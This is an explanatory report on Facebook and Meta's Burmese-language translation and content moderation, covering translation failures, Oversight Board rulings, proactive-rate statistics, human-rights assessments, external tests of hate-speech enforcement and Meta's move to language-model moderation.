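Facebook had restored the feature by October 2019. Facebook AI's *Recent advances in low-resource machine translation* (2019) listed Burmese among the languages the company's apps had most recently begun to support. The competition system was too slow for a service handling nearly 6 billion translations a day, so Facebook used the output of such large models to train smaller, faster ones. The article reported that translations from Sinhala and Nepali had improved from "useful" to "good", but did not rate those from Burmese.

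The feature failed again three months later, when China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Myanmar on 17 and 18 January 2020. Aung San Suu Kyi's official page posted a statement about the visit in Burmese, and Facebook's English translation repeatedly called Xi "Mr Shithole" (McPherson 2020, *Facebook apologizes after vulgar translation of Chinese leader's name*). Facebook's translation of a headline in *The Irrawaddy*, a Myanmar news outlet, contained the same error. Google's translation tool did not make the mistake. Facebook took more than 24 hours to correct it and disabled translation from Burmese again, Global Voices reported.

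This time Facebook said that Xi's name was missing from its Burmese database, so the system had guessed, and that similar words beginning with "xi" or "shi" produced the same obscenity, according to DispatchLIVE's *Facebook says technical error caused vulgar translation* (2020). "Database" presumably means the text the program had learned from. Julian Wheatley, a specialist in Burmese quoted in Language Log's *President Shithole*, noted that the name sounds close to three Burmese words for excrement and the anus. He thought the program had produced the nearest phrase that made sense, though he called this explanation "a bit far-fetched".

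Facebook's account does not involve Zawgyi. It fits the general pattern of a program guessing at an unknown word without indicating any uncertainty. The account does not establish what went wrong in 2018, when Facebook was probably running an older model. The unfamiliar word in that case may have been *kalar*, "kill", or neither.

### How well current systems translate Burmese

Translation of ordinary Burmese sentences has improved greatly since then. Aung and colleagues tested dozens of language models on 850 sentences in each direction, using Burmese versions that native speakers had checked and revised. Another program estimated the quality of each translation, and the researchers converted its ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The results below include three models from Meta, the name Facebook's parent company adopted in 2021. The figures in brackets are the models' sizes in billions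 of parameters, the numbers adjusted in training.

| Model | Company | Translation score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 90.2 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 87.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (400) | Meta | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | Meta | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | Meta | 20.7 |

A score of 90 does not mean that 90 per cent of the sentences were right, and the scale is not comparable with BLEU. The ranking is still informative, with the best models of 2025 far ahead of the small ones and Meta's much improved within about a year. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the table probably understates what is possible now.

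The test sentences are formal, however, and one reports a tennis result from Brisbane. High scores on them show little about how well a system translates threats written in slang with deliberate misspellings. Aung and colleagues also translated another English dataset into Burmese with Google Translate, found that it sometimes reversed the meaning, and had the sentences translated by hand instead.

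Small models can translate well if they are trained for it. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), Meta's paper on a translation system for more than 1,600 languages, reported that specialised models with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched or beat a general model with 70 billion. It also found that general models can often understand a poorly supported language but fail to write it properly. If that holds for Burmese, translating a post into English is easier than translating one into Burmese, and translation into English is what would have mattered in the "rainbow" case.

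### Translation for staff who could not read Burmese

A good translation program would have helped Facebook's early reviewers in Manila, who knew no Burmese. The 2018 feature could have made moderation worse, because a reviewer who relied on it would have seen a harmless remark about a rainbow and left the post up.

Reuters reported no case in which a bad machine translation affected a moderator's decision. Facebook's contractor had hired Burmese speakers by the time Reuters tested the translation feature, so its errors probably had little effect on their decisions. Facebook AI wrote in 2019 that progress in translating languages with little data would also improve the detection of posts that broke the rules. The company said its translation and moderation systems were separate, but both could benefit from the same research.

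### The Oversight Board's Burmese cases

Translation also matters when users dispute a removal. Since 2020 they have been able to appeal to the Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Facebook. In two Burmese cases, the Board's translators read the decisive words differently from Facebook.

The Oversight Board's earlier case, *Myanmar post about Muslims*, concerned an October 2020 post with photographs of a Syrian toddler who had drowned on the way to Europe. The user contrasted Muslims' muted response to China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority, with killings in France over cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad. Facebook translated one sentence as "[i]t's indeed something's wrong with Muslims psychologically" and removed the post because its rules banned claims that a religious group was mentally deficient. The Board's translators read the sentence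 as "[t]hose male Muslims have something wrong in their mindset" and thought the wording might be intolerant but was not derogatory.

The Board overturned the removal on 28 January 2021, partly because of the translation. It also read the sentence as part of a comment on inconsistent reactions to events in two countries, and its experts advised that calling Muslims mentally ill was not a significant theme of anti-Muslim rhetoric in Myanmar. Meta's *Case on Uyghur Muslims* confirms that the company restored the post.

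The outcome of the other case, the Oversight Board's *Myanmar bot*, depended on the meaning of one word. In April 2021, two months after the army seized power in a coup, a user suggested ways to cut off the army's money and swore at *ta-yote* over Hong Kong. *Ta-yote* can mean either China or Chinese people. Facebook's regional team translated the phrase as "fucking Chinese", and the company removed the post under its rule against attacking people for their national origin, which allowed attacks on countries.

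The Board consulted two translators, one in Myanmar and one abroad. Both were sure the word meant the Chinese state here. The passage was about China's financial policies, and the post used terms that Myanmar's government and the Chinese embassy use for each other. The Board gave less weight to the fact that about 500,000 people had seen the post and none had reported it. It ordered Facebook to restore the post.

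Four reviewers from Facebook's Burmese team had judged the post or a shared copy of it, and all found a violation, so better translation software would not have prevented this removal. Facebook told the Board that it treated the phrase as referring to people as well as the state unless the user made clear that only the state was meant. The public rules did not mention this default. The Board thought that this user had given enough context, and questioned the reviewers' guidance and training. It recommended that Facebook provide its internal instructions in the language in which reviewers work.

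The case began when Facebook automatically selected a shared copy of the post as possible training material for a classifier. A reviewer labelled the copy as hate speech, and an automated account then sent the original for review. If Facebook kept that label, it gave the classifier an example in which criticism of a government was wrongly labelled as hatred towards a people.

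## The promised classifiers, the BSR assessment and later results

In August 2018, the day after Reuters published its investigation, Facebook said it was "investing heavily in artificial intelligence" to flag Burmese posts before users reported them. It also promised that by the end of the year it would have at least 100 reviewers who knew Myanmar's languages. By November it had 99, according to *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018).

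Warofka, a Facebook product policy manager, added that the company now also used its software to look for graphic violence and for violent or dehumanising comments. Facebook would show flagged material to fewer people while a reviewer checked it. In *Additional Steps to Protect Myanmar's 2020 Election* (2020), Facebook extended this treatment to posts that its software flagged as likely hate speech.

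Facebook had very nearly kept its promise on reviewers. It is harder to tell whether the software worked, because Facebook's main evidence was the proactive rate.

### Why the proactive rate is not recall

The proactive rate is the share of removed content that Facebook found before a user reported it. For hate speech in Myanmar, Facebook put the rate at 13 per cent in the last quarter of 2017 and 52 per cent in the second quarter of 2018. Unlike recall, the rate doesn't account for hate speech that stayed up.

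Suppose that 100,000 posts break the rules. Facebook's systems find 5,200 of them, users report another 4,800, and the company removes all 10,000. The proactive rate is 5,200 / 10,000, or 52 per cent, while recall, measured against all the rule-breaking posts, is 5,200 / 100,000, or 5.2 per cent. If users report only 1,000 posts, Facebook removes only 6,200, and the proactive rate rises to 5,200 / 6,200, or 84 per cent. Recall is still 5.2 per cent because the systems find as many posts as before.

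Something similar seems to have happened in Myanmar. Warofka gave a figure for the third quarter of 2018, and Rafael Frankel, a Facebook policy director, gave Mizzima, a Myanmar news outlet, one for the end of 2019. *How Facebook Is Preparing for Myanmar’s 2020 Election* (Frankel, 2020) gives two more. The last two columns below are calculated from the totals and the rates.

| Quarter | Hate speech items acted on | Proactive rate | Found first by Facebook | Reported first by users |
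|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2018 | about 64,000 | 63% | 40,000 | 24,000 |
| Q4 2019 | about 50,000 | 85% | 42,500 | 7,500 |
| Q1 2020 | 51,000 | 83% | 42,000 | 9,000 |
| Q2 2020 | 280,000 | 97.8% | 274,000 | 6,000 |

Between the third quarter of 2018 and the first quarter of 2020, the share of removed posts that Facebook found itself rose by 20 percentage points, but the number it found hardly grew. Most of the rise came from a fall in removals that began with a user's report. Users may have reported less, Facebook may have rejected more of their reports, or there may have been less hate speech to report.

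In the second quarter of 2020, Facebook found more than six times as many items as in the quarter before. Frankel credited investment in detection technology, but a surge in hate speech or a lower threshold for removal could also have raised the number. Facebook did not say how many of the 280,000 removals were mistakes.

In 2022 Amnesty International quoted an internal Facebook document from July 2019, which estimated that the company acted against about 2 per cent of hate speech across the whole platform. This estimate comes closer to measuring recall, though recall in Myanmar could have been higher or lower.

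### The BSR assessment

Warofka's announcement accompanied *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), a study by the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) that Facebook commissioned and paid for. Facebook could comment before BSR finished the study, but BSR kept editorial control. Between May and September 2018, BSR consulted about 60 people over two visits to Myanmar, one of which was for discussions that Facebook managed. It also interviewed Facebook employees.

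BSR stressed that its assessment was not an audit and that it had no mandate to judge how effectively Facebook carried out its policies. It repeated the rates of 13 and 52 per cent from Facebook's announcement. The assessment is therefore useful for understanding what people in Myanmar wanted and what Facebook intended, but it is not independent evidence that the classifiers worked.

Some of the people BSR consulted doubted that the promised classifiers would work well in Burmese. One thought that artificial intelligence might struggle with Burmese sentence structure and with "the lack of data to support machine learning in Burmese". BSR expected accuracy to improve as Facebook gathered more cases. Facebook told BSR that AI's main role was to find posts for people to review. Reviewers could then catch the software's false alarms, but they would see the posts it missed only if users reported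 them.

BSR advised Facebook to keep investing in automation. Interviewees had suggested using it to find copies of posts the company had already removed. Facebook had failed to do this for both the Myanmar groups and the UN investigators. Some interviewees also warned that automatic removal could threaten free expression. BSR urged Facebook to support the move to Unicode, and Warofka agreed that Zawgyi made automatic detection harder.

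BSR also recommended a Myanmar edition of Facebook's enforcement report, covering how common rule-breaking content was, how much Facebook removed, how it found it and how quickly it acted. Data on how common the content was would have helped outsiders estimate recall. Warofka agreed that publishing more data would be valuable, and Facebook released the occasional totals in the table. But its regular enforcement reports still had no figures for individual countries in 2026, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026).

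### "Directly linked"

The most disputed part of the assessment concerned responsibility. BSR used the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which distinguish companies that cause or contribute to a harm from those whose products are only linked to it. Companies in the first group should stop causing or contributing to the harm and help to remedy it, while those in the second should use their influence to reduce it but do not have to provide a remedy themselves.

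BSR judged that Facebook was "directly linked" to hate speech and incitement through its users' actions but did not cause or contribute to them. It judged wrongful deletions more harshly, writing that Facebook did contribute to a violation of free expression when it removed a harmless post by mistake. This distinction is hard to reconcile with Facebook's four refusals to remove the post that the UN investigators reported, because leaving that post up was as much the company's decision as deleting it would have been.

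*Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar*, a critique on the international law blog Opinio Juris, accused BSR of avoiding the past. The UN principles require a company to "identify and assess" harms, whereas BSR had set out to "identify and prioritize" them. The critic also complained that BSR had not addressed the Fact-Finding Mission's criticism of Facebook or tried to consider whether the company was directly linked to the harm. The last point is wrong, since BSR concluded that Facebook was directly linked. The complaint about the past is fairer, since BSR itself described its list of harms and its advice as "focused on the future, rather than the past".

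BSR's position has some merit. Users, many of them in a covert military network, wrote the posts, and BSR noted that the relationship between posts and violence was not fully understood. It had also made clear that it was not conducting a fact-finding mission. To find that Facebook contributed to the violence, BSR would have needed evidence about the company's own conduct, which was hard to gather without an audit.

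Four years later, Amnesty International had more of that evidence. It used leaked documents to argue that Facebook's ranking and recommendation systems actively spread content that incited violence, and that Meta had therefore contributed to the harm. If Amnesty is right about the ranking, "directly linked" is too weak a description, because Meta designed those systems and chose to run them.

### The internal documents of 2021

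The leaked documents came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee whose lawyers gave them to the US Congress in 2021. *Violent hate speech continues to thrive on Facebook in Myanmar*, an Associated Press report published by CBS News, describes those on Myanmar. In May 2020 an employee wrote that a text classifier for hate speech was available but nobody was using or maintaining it. A document from June 2020 mentioned "significant gaps" in detecting misinformation in Myanmar.

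Platformer's *The tier list*, based on the same leak, reported that Facebook had no misinformation classifiers for Myanmar and no hate speech classifiers for Ethiopia. Facebook had built a hate speech classifier for Burmese, but the employee complained that it was not being used.

That complaint dates from the quarter in which Facebook reported a proactive rate of 97.8 per cent. The complaint and the figure could both be true. Facebook may have switched the classifier on in June or used a different one, or it may have found most of the posts through word lists, copies of known posts and searches by staff. Its engineers had, for example, taught its systems Burmese slang for Muslims and Rohingya. Nothing published so far shows which method found the 274,000 items.

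Platformer also described a May 2019 note in which Facebook planned to make hate speech harder to report and to close some reports automatically, such as those about posts few people had seen. The note's author wrote that reviewers found no violation in 75 per cent of hate speech reports and could use their time better by looking for worse content. Such a policy would raise the proactive rate without improving detection. It could help explain why removals that began with a user's report fell so sharply in Myanmar between 2018 and late 2019, though Platformer did not report whether Facebook applied the policy there.

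Another measure reduced the reach of users who repeatedly broke the rules. In a test, it worked well in Ethiopia but poorly in Myanmar, and Facebook's engineers did not know why. BSR's assessment found that many people in Myanmar had between two and six accounts and usually shared posts by copying the text. This may explain the poor result, because limiting one account would do little to stop a post from spreading.

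Facebook wrote in *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* (2021) that it had hired more people with work experience in Myanmar. Frankel told the Associated Press that the company had a team of more than 100 Burmese speakers but would not give the exact number. An outside estimate put the number of users at 28.7 million, which would be 287,000 per speaker with a team of 100, compared with 300,000 or more in June 2018.

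### The advertisement test of 2022

In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's review of advertisements, and described the results in *Facebook approves adverts containing hate speech inciting violence and genocide* (Progressive Voice, 2022). It took eight examples of hate speech against the Rohingya from the UN Fact-Finding Mission's report and submitted each as an advertisement in Burmese. Some called for killing, some compared the Rohingya to animals, and one warned of a "Muslim invasion". Facebook approved all eight. Global Witness had scheduled the advertisements for a future date and deleted them before anyone could see them.

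The Diplomat's *Facebook Fails to Detect Hate Speech Against Rohingya, Report Claims* (2022) noted that the sample was small. If Facebook's review had rejected half of such advertisements, and each decision was independent, the chance of all eight getting through would have been 1 in 256. If it had rejected a fifth, the chance would have been about 1 in 6. The eight approvals are therefore strong evidence that Facebook did not have a good filter, but the result doesn't show whether it had a poor one or none. The examples had been in a public UN report for more than three years, so Facebook could have added them to a blocklist.

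The test does not show how well Facebook's classifiers handled ordinary posts. Global Witness argued that it was reasonable to expect Facebook to apply the same detection to advertisements and posts, but Facebook has revealed little about how it reviews advertisements. Global Witness also submitted its examples as images, so software had to extract the words before it could classify them. An image contains no code points, so Zawgyi cannot have hidden these words from the software as it could in a typed post.

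Global Witness' *Exposing social media platforms’ failures to protect their users* lists five investigations in which Facebook rejected none of the group's test advertisements. This points to weak advertisement review in general, not only in Burmese.

### Human Rights Myanmar's test of reports and appeals

Human Rights Myanmar ran a larger test between August 2025 and July 2026, searching for hate speech on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. It collected posts that it judged serious enough for international law to permit or require their restriction, 232 of them on Facebook. More than half of these targeted the Rohingya. Three-quarters contained slurs or mockery, and 61 per cent accused a whole group of being criminals or a threat.

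The researchers watched each post for a month, reported those that remained, and appealed whenever Facebook rejected a report. They used ordinary accounts inside Myanmar with no visible link to the organisation.

| Stage | Posts that disappeared | Posts still online |
|---|---|---|
| After one month, before any report by the researchers | 132 | 100 |
| After their reports | 3 | 97 |
| After their appeals | 13 | 84 |

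Of the 100 reports, Facebook accepted 3, rejected 89 and never decided the other 8. It took a median of 4 days to decide reports and 6.5 days to decide appeals. In 2018, the Myanmar groups had complained of waits of about 48 hours. A chart in the study shows 140 deletions after the reporting stage, but this must be an error, because the 132 earlier deletions and the 3 accepted reports add up to 135. That total also fits the 97 posts still online.

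Facebook rejected most reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the researchers sent them, and most appeals after exactly 156 hours. Accepted reports showed no such pattern. Human Rights Myanmar suggested that a program might be rejecting reports once they reached a deadline, without anyone assessing them, but acknowledged that Facebook might instead be processing reports in batches. The 2019 note makes automatic closure more plausible, since Facebook had already planned it for some reports.

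The 132 early disappearances are closer to a measure of recall than anything in Facebook's figures, but they could overstate or understate it. Facebook shows the same notice whether it removed a post or the author deleted it, so its systems may have removed fewer than 132. But the researchers could not count posts that Facebook had removed before they found them.

They found their posts through keyword searches, recommendations and tips from other groups, so the sample does not represent all hate speech in Myanmar. For ethical reasons, they reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the results. Facebook may have handled those posts better or worse than the ones in the sample. Only two or three posts in the sample called for imminent violence, and all of them stayed up.

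The 3 per cent success rate applies to posts that had already been online for a month. Facebook's systems or reviewers may have cleared some of them, and reports on new posts might succeed more often. Facebook may also have disagreed that all 100 posts broke its rules, since the researchers judged them by international law rather than the Community Standards.

### The policy change of January 2025

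In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would aim for "more speech and fewer mistakes". Meta would focus its automated systems on illegal content and severe violations, and do less to look for other rule-breaking posts. It also lifted restrictions on what users could say about topics such as immigration. *Meta/Facebook changes threaten Myanmar’s digital space* (2025), a statement on the change, objected that Meta was applying American political priorities to a country where discriminatory speech targets the Rohingya. The concern is understandable because hostility to the Rohingya often takes the form of denying that they belong in Myanmar.

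Worldwide removals for hateful conduct, Meta's current term for hate speech, fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025, according to figures that Human Rights Myanmar took from the company's reports. The proactive rate fell from 95 per cent to between 66 and 74 per cent. Removals prompted by user reports therefore stayed well under a million, while those that Meta initiated fell from about 11.6 million to less than 2 million, so this time the lower rate reflects less detection. It is unclear how much of the decline was in removals of hate speech and how much was in mistaken removals of harmless posts, which Meta said it wanted to reduce.

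Human Rights Myanmar was careful not to blame the policy for what it found. Its study began seven months after the announcement, so it has no earlier test for comparison, and Meta's figures do not show what happened in Myanmar.

### Language models take over from reviewers

Meta has since begun to replace reviewers with large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that can follow written instructions. According to the US radio station WYSU (2025), Meta reported in spring 2025 that the models were "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas". It was also using the models to remove from reviewers' queues posts that clearly broke no rules.

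Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported Meta's announcement in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside contractors. One such contractor is Accenture, which ran the Burmese operation in 2018. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, quoted Meta as saying that people would still review content and that AI "doesn't replace human judgment". By June, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta expected them to handle nine out of ten tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. In 2018, by contrast, Meta told BSR that AI was mainly there to find posts for people to judge.

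The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research in October into how companies should use large language models. A month later, Meta employees told The Guardian that the new systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongly removed posts. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 per cent more violations (Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026).

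Those figures are averages, and Meta's reply gave none for Burmese. If one mistake in a hundred had been on a Burmese post, mistakes in Burmese could double and change the overall figure by only about one percentage point. The models may still be an improvement for Myanmar, given how much better they have become at translating Burmese, but only a test on Burmese posts could show it.
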